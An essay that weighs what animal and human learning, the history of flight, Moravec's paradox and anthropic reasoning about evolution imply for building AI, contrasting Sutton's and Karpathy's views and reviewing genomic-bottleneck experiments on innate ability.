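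What a plane and a bird share is lift. A wing pushes air downwards, and the air pushes the wing up. In level flight the lift equals the weight:

W = ½ρv²SC

Here W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, v the speed and S the area of the wings. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air, and 0.6 is a reasonable value for cruising. For a herring gull, which weighs about a kilogram and has about 0.18 square metres of wing, the formula gives a speed of about 44 km/h near the ground. For a Boeing 747 weighing 350 tonnes, with 510 square metres of wing, it gives about 875 km/h in the thin air at 35,000 feet. Both figures are close to their actual cruising speeds.

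Unlike a plane, a bird flaps its wings, and each stroke provides both lift and thrust. A plane's thrust comes from its engines, and George Cayley proposed this separation of lift and thrust in 1799. The formula treats the gull as if it were gliding. The air around a beating wing is harder to analyse, and the National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight* reports that the rules researchers derived from fixed-wing aircraft do not work for animals.

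Aviation pioneers did learn from birds. Otto Lilienthal studied the curved wings of storks, and Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards regain their balance by twisting their wing tips, which helped him and his brother Orville work out how to steer. They could tell what was worth copying because they could measure how well it worked. Lilienthal tested wing shapes on a rotating arm, and the Wrights built a wind tunnel.

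AI researchers have no quantity that means the same thing in a squirrel and in a language model, as lift does in a gull and a jet, and no law that connects such a quantity to things an engineer can change. They would need both for the comparison to help them work out whether learning throughout life is like lift, which every heavier-than-air flying machine needs, or like flapping, which a plane can do without. Sutton in effect believes it is like lift, while Karpathy thinks it might be like flapping. The history of flight fits both views, so it doesn't show which is right.

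There are a few candidates for such a law. Developers have found that a language model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as they increase its size, data and computation. But nobody can measure that error in a squirrel. The temporal-difference error occurs in both monkeys and programs, but it describes only one way of learning, and an engineer can't use it to predict how capable the learner will become. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), the roboticist Russ Tedrake compares the state of his field to the early study of electricity, when Volta's generation stuck electrodes in frogs and Maxwell's equations were still decades away. His comparison seems to apply to intelligence generally.

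Engineers can make progress without a complete theory. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that powered flight depended mainly on engines. Flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, and he concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first but not in which decade. Early planes flew without matching birds' ability to soar, land on rough ground or fly on very little energy. He therefore says that critics who point to something brains have and machines lack must also show that AI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon.

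That is a fair demand to make of Sutton, though the decisive variable is much easier to identify afterwards. In 1903 Samuel Langley's aircraft had an engine similar in weight to the Wrights' and about four times as powerful, and it fell into the Potomac nine days before they flew. Kokotajlo himself considers flight only weak evidence about AI.

The comparison also overlooks that language models are made from the products of human learning, whereas planes aren't made from birds. Developers train the models on text by people, who learned much of what they wrote by living and trying things. A model can know how to prepare manioc safely without repeating the experience that produced the method, but this doesn't show that anyone could have discovered the method without experience.

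### Moravec's paradox

The paradox that Sutton cited, that chess is easier for computers than seeing or moving about, comes from *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined our senses and muscles for about a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought reasoning might not be very hard in itself, and that it seems harder to us than seeing because we are much less skilled at it.

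If Moravec is right about what is easy for computers, machines are hard to rank on a ladder that runs from insects up through mice and monkeys to people, because a machine can reach some of the top rungs while still missing several near the bottom. A chatbot, for example, is far better than a bee at algebra but far worse at landing on a flower in the wind. Failure at a squirrel's tasks would then be poor evidence that machines are far from doing intellectual work. By the same reasoning, a machine that does well at mathematics may be no closer to climbing a tree. Moravec nevertheless used a ladder himself, based on computing power. He forecast robots with roughly the minds of lizards by 2010, mice by 2020, monkeys by 2030 and people by 2040.

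The paradox may also not be a general law. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it, and that it comes from the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Researchers aren't interested in tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. With those left out, the remaining tasks are bound to show the pattern Moravec described. Lists of what is hard for machines can also go out of date quickly. The essay points out that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012.

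### The record at the end of 2026

Machines' abilities have grown most strikingly in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, and that AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

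The work took about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search while Claude proposed and developed the arguments, some of which Alpöge does not yet understand. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes him as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

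None of these results came from a machine that learned the way a growing squirrel does. Sutton could still claim some credit, because developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning. But that training starts from human text and uses tasks that engineers have chosen, so it is some way from the continual learning he recommends.

Robots have improved too, though less evenly. In early 2026 Quanta Magazine asked two leading roboticists whether their best-known humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was completely solved either. One reason is that most current systems learn which positions to move through but not how hard to push, and videos of people at work contain little information about force. A robot can get around this by moving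 slowly, which is why Boston Dynamics' Atlas dances gracefully but handles car parts very slowly. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) observes that AI can design molecules no chemist would have thought of, but robots in laboratories still have trouble holding a pipette.

Robots have also begun to do housework. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, they made beds and tidied rooms, and one stopped hanging laundry to collect a package, then resumed, according to The Business Times' *'My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix'*. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean homes for $30 a session of up to an hour. But a trained operator controls each robot remotely, according to ekriti.gr's *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*.

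The operators show that a robot's body can already do useful housework when a human controls it. Tedrake makes the same point and thinks engineers mainly lack better control. But the body is also a limitation, because robot hands are less sensitive than human ones, says the roboticist Ludovic Righetti in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch.

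The same article also offers some support for Karpathy's side. It reports that OpenAI's language model Astra, which was not designed for the physical world, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when someone connects it to a robot arm and a camera. Rodney Brooks, who has been building robots since the 1980s, is much less hopeful about current methods. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicts that the successful humanoids of fifteen years from now will look like neither today's machines nor people.

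This record fits Moravec's paradox only roughly. Backflips are a bodily skill, yet robots can do them, while many robots struggle to pick up a glass of water, as speakers at a conference told Fortune (2025). A machine can easily practise both backflips and mathematical proofs and get accurate feedback, because Lean can check a proof and a robot in a simulator can fall over a million times without breaking anything. The result can be what Nvidia's Jim Fan calls a "blind gymnast", a robot that performs its routine perfectly but fails when it meets an obstacle such as a kerb or a small child.

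Text is well suited to learning by prediction. LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* that a model can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video.

This evidence supports the best reply to Karpathy, which is that success without animal-like learning shows only that such learning is unnecessary for the tasks in question, not for every task. So far, the successes have come mostly where systems can practice many times and get good feedback. A squirrel has only one body and must learn from few falls. LeCun says current AI doesn't come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning. His claim about planning is hard to defend for mathematics and software after the past few months, but his claim about the physical world still looks right.

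Karpathy could answer that nobody thinks less of a plane because it can't land on a branch as a bird can. That is a good answer if the aim is to build something useful, but a weaker one if the aim is AGI in the sense of a machine that can learn the whole range of things people do, since some of those things are closer to what animals do well than to what language models do well.

### What would change their minds

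Sutton already treats mathematics as a special case, so a language model proving another famous theorem is unlikely to change his mind. Karpathy shouldn't be troubled by another clumsy robot, because he expects language models to have uneven abilities.

Sutton would have more reason to reconsider if a model with frozen weights and a file of notes took a job whose details nobody had written down and, after a year, did it as well as a person who had learned it from experience. The evidence would be even stronger if the job involved physical work in places the model had never seen.

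For Karpathy, the evidence would be an algorithm that learns from experience alone in a messy environment. He told Patel that a single algorithm able to learn everything by itself would be incredible, but that he wasn't sure one exists. He doesn't count AlphaZero, which mastered Go without any human games, because he regards Go as a simple, closed world. An agent from Sutton's Oak Lab that started without human text and learned to look after a real household would be much harder to dismiss.

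The most likely outcome may be a mixture, in which developers pretrain a model on human data and then let it keep learning. Sutton's colleague Javed has no objection to pretraining if the learning continues afterwards, and Karpathy wants models to become more like animals, so both sides could claim such a system as a success. A controlled comparison would be more useful. Researchers could put two copies of the same pretrained network into robots that work in the same unfamiliar homes for several months. One copy would keep its weights fixed and rely on notes, while the other would go on adjusting its weights. Lifelong changes to the weights would look unnecessary, at least for housework, if the first copy kept up with the second, and more like a requirement if it fell further behind every month.

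## What brains prove to be possible

As an existence proof, the appeal to animals needs only two premises:

1. Brains are physical systems.
2. Some brains learn as people do, which means throughout life, from experience, and across a very wide range of tasks.
3. Therefore a physical system can learn as people do.

Anyone who thinks a non-physical soul does part of the learning will reject the first premise, but few AI researchers think this. The second premise is an everyday observation. Taken literally, the conclusion adds little to the fact that brains exist. People who use the argument usually want a stronger conclusion, and each of the four common ones needs an extra premise.

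### From possible to soon

The most modest conclusion is that people could build a machine that learns this way. This follows if what a thing can learn doesn't depend on whether it was manufactured or grown. It probably doesn't, since a machine that matched a brain cell by cell should behave as the brain does.

Brains show that some machine can learn, but concluding that a digital computer can do the same requires assuming that a program can reproduce how the brain learns. The physicist Roger Penrose denied this in 1989, arguing that mathematicians can see truths that no computation would deliver, and that the brain must therefore use physics that computers can't simulate. Few neuroscientists have agreed with him. A more common objection is that a simulation is not the real thing, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. That may matter for whether a computer can feel anything,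 but a simulated learner that gets better at chess does win more games.

A human brain also runs on about 20 watts and needs only one childhood's experience. Concluding that a computer could manage with the same power and experience assumes that chips can do the brain's work about as efficiently as nerve cells, and that the child didn't start with anything that took a great deal of resources to produce. Either assumption could be false without affecting the first two conclusions. For example, a computer could match a squirrel's abilities even if it needed far more power. Oak Lab's plan for an agent that learns on 20 watts depends on the assumption about chips.

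The boldest conclusion is that engineers can find the method soon. It assumes that people can find in years or decades what evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. Birds showed people that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before the Wright brothers first flew in 1903.

### An undiscovered learning method

Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, draws all four conclusions in *Foom & Doom 1* and goes further. He reserves the term AGI for a system that could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Groups of people have done this without divine intervention to keep the project on track, he writes, so some algorithm can do it. He believes that LLMs never will, though he doesn't argue for this in the essay. If he is right, the algorithm must be different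 from the one LLMs use.

Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks it is in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he regards as one learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. Readers who doubt this can apply his argument to the whole brain. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes also infers that nobody has found the core. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of the cortex. If one were correct and complete, a simulation based on it could see, talk and run companies, but existing simulations can do far less.

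He guesses that a human-level system could both learn everything from scratch and run on roughly one gaming graphics card. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects it to take between 0 and 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. In 2025 he estimated that superintelligence was "probably" 5 to 25 years away. He desperately hopes that the researchers looking for the method will fail until someone knows how to make it safe.

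Brains prove that some method can reach human abilities, but not that the method is new. A reader who commented on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that brains can't run the standard training algorithm for neural networks in its usual form, so even if the cortex used something equivalent, we might not recognise it. In that case, people and language models could differ mainly in what they start with and what they learn from. Alternatively, two quite different methods may both reach those abilities.

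The argument from the genome also has a gap. A small genome limits how long the description of the brain's design can be, but not how hard the design is to find. Similarly, a good password has only a dozen or so characters but could take centuries to guess.

### Would someone have found it by now?

Companies have spent many billions of dollars looking for better ways to build AI, and one objection is that they would have found a far more powerful method if it existed. Byrnes associates this argument with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly when people could have had them years earlier, but he gives examples of this happening, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025.

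Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, but that was no reason to think a proof didn't exist. Levent Alpöge and Claude have since proved it, and the example now partly supports his argument and partly weakens it.

It helps his case because generations of mathematicians had missed something that was there to find. An earlier result is even closer to what he has in mind. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. The ideas needed for a better learning method could likewise already exist without anyone having combined them.

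But Byrnes had also suggested that the proof might look elegant in hindsight, as many do, and so far no one has found a simple one. The existing proof is 17 million lines long. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a rival draft written without AI runs to 900 pages, and mathematicians are still working through it. Proofs that a computer can check are much longer than ordinary ones, and someone may yet find a short argument.

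The proof is harder to reconcile with what Byrnes says about language models. He wrote that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for them, and that in the search for a new method they would be helpful tools in the same category as Google or a programmer's editor. In mathematics, at least, a language model has now gone well past that ceiling. It may not be able to do the same for a company's business plan, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. But the search for a learning algorithm is largely mathematics and code, so a language model could well find the method Byrnes describes, if it exists.

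The comments under his essay contain a better version of the objection. Evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless when it appears, so the brain's method is probably a collection of perhaps twenty separately useful tricks. Researchers who found the first few would have a somewhat better system, which they would combine with language models and run on the biggest computers available. The new approach would then appear years before anyone could train it on a gaming card, and it would improve gradually.

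Byrnes replied that a system missing any essential part would do nothing that language models can't do already, so nobody would be impressed until it was nearly finished. He agrees that the brain has several useful parts, including temporal-difference learning, but says AI researchers already know about those. Another commenter compared the problem to building a steam engine. Inventors arrived at the modern engine through a series of cruder ones that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. This is a good answer if researchers work by taking brains apart, but a poor one if they build an agent up from parts and test it as they go, as Sutton hopes to.

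### Is experience enough?

Sutton needs the existence proof to show, more specifically, that a machine could learn what it needs from its own experience without starting from human examples. Karpathy says people usually offer AlphaZero and animals as proof, and he doubts both.

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. As Michael Nielsen points out, it started with only the rules. Its predecessor AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games, and AlphaZero became the stronger player. Sutton expects language models, which also begin with what people have done, to be surpassed in the same way.

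Karpathy thinks Go is too closed a world to prove much, "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe". AlphaZero was given the rules, so it could work out exactly what each move would lead to. Every game ended in a clear result, and it could always start another. It played about 44 million games to learn chess. A later program, MuZero, learned how each game worked without being given the rules, and it mastered 57 Atari video games as well as the board games. MuZero therefore lacked one of AlphaZero's advantages, but it still had a score to aim at and could start over without limit, whereas a squirrel that misjudges a hawk can die from that one mistake.

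Byrnes uses AlphaZero differently, as a model of how quickly a machine that learns from scratch could pass human level once it got close. One of his commenters looked at the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, and found that it went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a single run. But even in a closed game, the climb was slower by other measures. The commenter noted that Go and chess programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

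Animals live in an open world, but Karpathy doesn't think they learn from experience alone. A newborn zebra is running after its mother within an hour. An untrained reinforcement-learning program starts with random actions, and a zebra that started by twitching its muscles at random couldn't keep up with its mother. Karpathy concludes that most of the zebra's ability comes from evolution, and that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. When Patel objected that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, Karpathy agreed that DNA must encode learning algorithms that take over after birth.

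An existence proof shows only that what actually happened is possible. If a squirrel is the product of both evolution and experience, Sutton can cite it to show that the two together are enough, but not that experience alone would be.

Byrnes's example of deaf children in Nicaragua seems to support Sutton. The children had not grown up with a language, and they created a new one with its own grammar, so they can't have learned the grammar by imitation. But this doesn't show that they got it from experience alone, because many linguists think that children inherit part of what they need for grammar.

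Sutton can still fairly reply that evolution had no human text to learn from either. Taken as one process, evolution and individual learning produced human intelligence with nobody to imitate, which proves that imitating people isn't the only way to produce it. But the process took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, so engineers would have to find a much more efficient version.

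### What evolution's success tells engineers

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines whether evolution's success is a reason to expect AI soon. Several authors, including Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably do it before long.

One way to use evolution's success would be to run it again on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ nerve cells at any one time, roughly a tenth of them in insects. A very simple simulation of one cell takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s). To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life:

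10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom's estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the models of the cells are. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip a lot of what evolution did, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would save 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

The other way is to treat evolution's success as a sign that the problem isn't very hard. Evolution produced human intelligence, the argument goes, so doing it can't have been extremely hard for evolution. It therefore shouldn't be extremely hard for engineers, so they will probably manage it before long. The last two steps depend on how good engineers are at finding new ideas, and evidence for that must come from outside evolution. The first step looks the safest but isn't, and Shulman and Bostrom spend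 most of their paper on it.

The difficulty is a selection effect. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Intelligent beings on that planet would still find that evolution produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. Planets where it never evolved have no one to observe that, so the fact that it evolved here may tell us nothing about how hard it was.

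### Two rules, two answers

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth tells us anything about how easily it evolves depends on the answer. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life. If intelligence is easy to evolve, all 1,000 produce a civilisation. If it is hard, exactly one does. Suppose also that all civilisations are the same size, and that we consider the two possibilities equally likely before taking our own existence into account. We then take into account that we exist, on a planet where intelligence evolved.

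Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. Every one of them lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. The observation has a probability of 1 either way, and nothing changes:

P(easy) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½

The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers like you. You multiply each probability by the number of civilisations:

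P(easy) = (½ × 1,000) / (½ × 1,000 + ½ × 1) ≈ 0.999

You would get the same 0.999 if you chose one of the planets at random and then found people on it. Those who take evolution's success at face value reason as if they had chosen Earth this way, but none of us chose Earth before looking.

With realistic numbers, the self-indication assumption can outweigh almost any other evidence. If the hard hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the assumption multiplies the odds in favour of easy evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who accepted it should risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even if all the biological evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. The assumption doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because we live on an old planet and see no sign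 of other civilisations, and very easy evolution would leave fewer observers in that position. Many people will doubt any rule that can outweigh so much evidence before anyone has collected it. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that they exist.

The self-sampling assumption also has a problem, since its answers can depend on who counts as an observer. But it does let us learn from biology if we look at things that weren't necessary for us to exist. Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example. Suppose it evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, and we initially consider the two equally likely. We could have existed even if echolocation hadn't evolved, so finding it on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

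### Crows and octopuses

Clever animals outside our line of descent provide the same kind of evidence. The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Our line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago. In a well-known experiment, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without any training and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. She may have been less inventive than she seemed, since Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that wild crows of her species also bend twigs into hooks. Either way, complex learning and tool use evolved more than once, and our existence did not require that.

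Evolution probably didn't need an unlikely accident to get from simple worms to something like a crow. Karpathy told Patel that the evolution of intelligence feels like a rare event, but that ravens slightly suggest it happened more than once, because their brains are built so differently from ours. Patel suggested that squirrel-level intelligence appeared right after the first burst of animal evolution some 600 million years ago, which might mean the algorithm behind it is simple. Those dates don't fit, because mammals appeared roughly 300 million years after that burst, and squirrels much later still.

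The independent cases leave open three possibilities, which Shulman lists in a set of slides. One is that human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve all the way up. Another is that the worm-like ancestor already had, by extraordinary luck, a kind of nervous system that was easy to extend. Crows and octopuses would have inherited it as we did, so their intelligence wouldn't show how unlikely that nervous system was. Eyes have a similar history, since animals evolved them many times but always with light-sensitive proteins from a shared ancestor.

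The remaining possibility is that the hard part is getting from a crow or a chimpanzee to a person. No other living species has made that step, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following. The brains of crows and octopuses could also work in a way that doesn't scale up, much as a chess program can't be extended into a general thinker. Patel mentioned a different explanation, which he attributed to Shulman and the writer Gwern Branwen. Birds may have a scalable design that they can't use, because a bird with a much bigger brain would be too heavy to fly.

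The timing of evolution puts some limit on how much luck was involved. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied what happens when intelligence requires a series of hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be spread out evenly, and the last one tends to come near the end. Earth will support life for about 5.5 billion years in all, and we appeared with about 1.1 billion still to go. With n hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least this early is

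(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ

This probability is 21% for seven steps, which is unremarkable, but about one in 70,000 for 50. The number of hard steps was therefore probably small, and it is very unlikely that more than one of them occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The same timing counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve, since evolving it took most of the time available.

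A single hard step between chimpanzees and humans, however, would be enough to keep an engineer who had built an artificial chimpanzee from reaching human-level intelligence. If that step was developing language and accumulated culture, developers of language models may have found a way around it, because they start from text written by people who already had both. Sutton's agent, which starts from its own experience, would have to develop them itself.

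## How much animals inherit and how much they learn

Sutton's agent would also have to learn whatever a young animal already has at birth. Whether an animal's learning can fairly be compared with a machine's depends on how much the animal is born with. Suppose a young squirrel needs 100 jumps to learn which branches will hold it, and a program that starts from random weights needs a million. If the squirrel is born with circuits that nearly do the job, its learning is like fine-tuning a trained model, and the untrained program is the wrong comparison. If that part of its brain starts out no more useful than random weights, the comparison is fair, and the squirrel has a far better way of learning.

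Karpathy's essay uses the newborn zebra as its main example of the first view. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because it helps a network avoid the "cold start problem" of learning from nothing, as evolution does for the zebra. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on what a zebra inherits.

### The evidence for innate behaviour

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, partly because animals have so little time to learn. One system for answering questions about pictures trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need about four months to get that many answers. Many AI researchers concluded that children must have a powerful way to learn without labels. Zador doubts this is the whole explanation,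 because other animals have even less time. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt.

Natural selection favours a good start. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give a simple model in which an animal survives each period with probability

1 − α(1 − c)

where c is the share of decisions it gets right and α is how much mistakes matter. If α is 0.1, a newborn that gets 94% right has a 0.6% chance of dying in the first period. One that gets only 10% right has a 9% chance. In their simulation, animals with high innate ability completely replaced those that had to learn everything, within several dozen generations. As they acknowledge, the model doesn't explain why the young of some mammals are helpless for so long.

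Burrowing mice provide some of the clearest evidence of inherited behavior. Oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just below the surface. A closely related species of deer mouse digs one short tunnel to a nest. Mice bred in laboratories for several generations still dig the burrows typical of their species in the wild, according to *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation*.

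Metz, Bedford and colleagues swapped pups between oldfield mice and deer mice to test whether the young learn to burrow from their parents (*Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, 2017). The swap made no detectable difference. Of 16 oldfield mice raised by deer mice, 8 dug an escape tunnel, compared with 22 of 53 raised by their own parents. None of the deer mice raised by oldfield mice dug one. Oldfield mice can dig a complete burrow at 17 days old, a week before they are usually weaned.

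Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, traced part of the difference to one stretch of DNA. They used repeated crossing to move less than 0.5% of the oldfield genome into the other species, and the average burrow grew from 11.0 to 13.6 centimetres. The mice made more use of a powerful backward kick that throws out loose sand, a movement both species already had, but didn't spend more time digging.

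These mice clearly inherit a good deal about how to dig, but Zador doesn't claim that animals inherit everything. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit trees are. Although the place-marking cells in a rat's brain begin to work the first time a pup explores outside the nest, the rat has to form a new map of each new place.

In a set of slides, Zador draws a stronger conclusion: "Animal learning is no better than machine learning." The evidence for innate behaviour doesn't show this, because an animal could be born with useful abilities and also learn better than a machine does.

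### What fits in a genome

If a zebra inherits the ability to run, its genome has to contain that ability in some form. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes

Patel's figure of three gigabytes, which he gave Karpathy, allows a whole byte for each base pair.

Zador compares the genome's capacity with what a complete wiring diagram would take. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with at least 1,000 connections (synapses) each, or 10¹⁴ in all. Picking out one target cell among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹. The full list would need

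10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording the strength of each connection. Even if each cell could connect to only 10,000 neighbours, specifying each connection would take about 13 bits, and the list would still be over 200,000 times too long. The space available is also much less than 750 megabytes. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the human genome. That is about 60 megabytes, which must also hold the instructions for building the rest of the body.

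A very small animal could inherit a complete list of the connections between its nerve cells. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, so there are 302², or about 91,000, possible connections. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, which is more than enough to record whether each connection exists.

A mammal's genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to contain rules for growing the brain instead. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. The genome's small size therefore doesn't show that a newborn brain can do little.

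Zador thinks the genome's limited space may even be useful, because it favours general rules over ones that fit a single situation. He points out that one lungfish species has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so ours could have been bigger. But most of the lungfish's extra DNA is repeated sequences, so its size is weak evidence of how much useful information a genome could hold.

### Building a network from a small genome

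Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules could produce a network that works without training. They used a small neural network to act as the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons builds the larger network.

To find a good genome, they trained the large network briefly on a task and then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They used the small network to build a new large one and repeated the process, 500 times for handwritten digits. The large network for that task had 636,010 adjustable numbers. A genome with 1,973, or 322 times fewer, produced a large network that recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% after full training without the genome and 10% by guessing. With 1,038-fold compression,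 the starting score was still 79%.

Other tasks gave similar results. On small colour photographs, 92-fold compression gave a starting score of 76%, against 89% after full training. Networks for the video game *BeamRider* still played very well from the start after about 3,500-fold compression. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, the main result used only 4.9-fold compression. The cheetah ran well from its first attempt, much like Karpathy's zebra. It also ran conventionally, whereas cheetahs that started from random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs.

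The photograph network's head start let it begin at a higher level, but to the researchers' surprise, it then learned no faster, improving along the same curve as a network that started from random weights. An animal could likewise look like a fast learner just because it starts near the end of the curve.

A genome for one task sometimes helped with another. A genome evolved on photographs helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did, even though it was 92 times smaller than those weights. But a genome for handwritten digits made it slightly harder to learn to recognise clothes, so inherited structure can also hinder learning when a new task requires something different.

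*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built as a chain of identical modules, with a small genome that generates the connections between them. Two 80-cell modules have 6,400 connections between them, so each added module normally increases the number of values to train. With the genome, the number of trained values stayed almost constant as the tasks got harder. The tasks were narrow tests of working memory, such as deciding whether the last several digits contained an odd or even number of ones.

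All these experiments achieved far less compression than the human genome does for the brain. SciTechDaily reports that the human genome implies 400,000-fold compression, over 100 times the best figure for *BeamRider*. Shuvaev and colleagues also used each trained network's weights to update the genome, as if a zebra's practice could alter its DNA, and they call this biologically unrealistic. Their results make it plausible that a small genome can encode a working skill, but they don't show how much skill real genomes encode.

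Real development is also less exact. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant in which the genome sets a range of likely strengths for each connection, so the same genome can build somewhat different brains.

### The case that most of the brain learns from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) objects that Zador treats the whole brain alike. Byrnes believes that over 90% of the human brain by volume is useless at birth, meaning that its signals help the animal no more often than chance would. He includes the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, about 10%. These parts still inherit a lot, including their learning rules, large-scale layout and settings such as how fast each area learns, but they inherit nothing equivalent to trained weights.

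In this view, innate behaviour comes mainly from the brainstem and hypothalamus, which also guide the learning of other behaviour. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mice run. Byrnes's view is therefore consistent with both the newborn zebra and the burrowing mice. Harringmeyer and colleagues suggest looking in the spinal cord for the circuits behind the extra kicks, and finding them there would fit his view. His view also fits a 1976 study in which Lars-Magnus Bjursten and colleagues found that cats that had lost their cortex soon after birth could still walk, eat and groom themselves.

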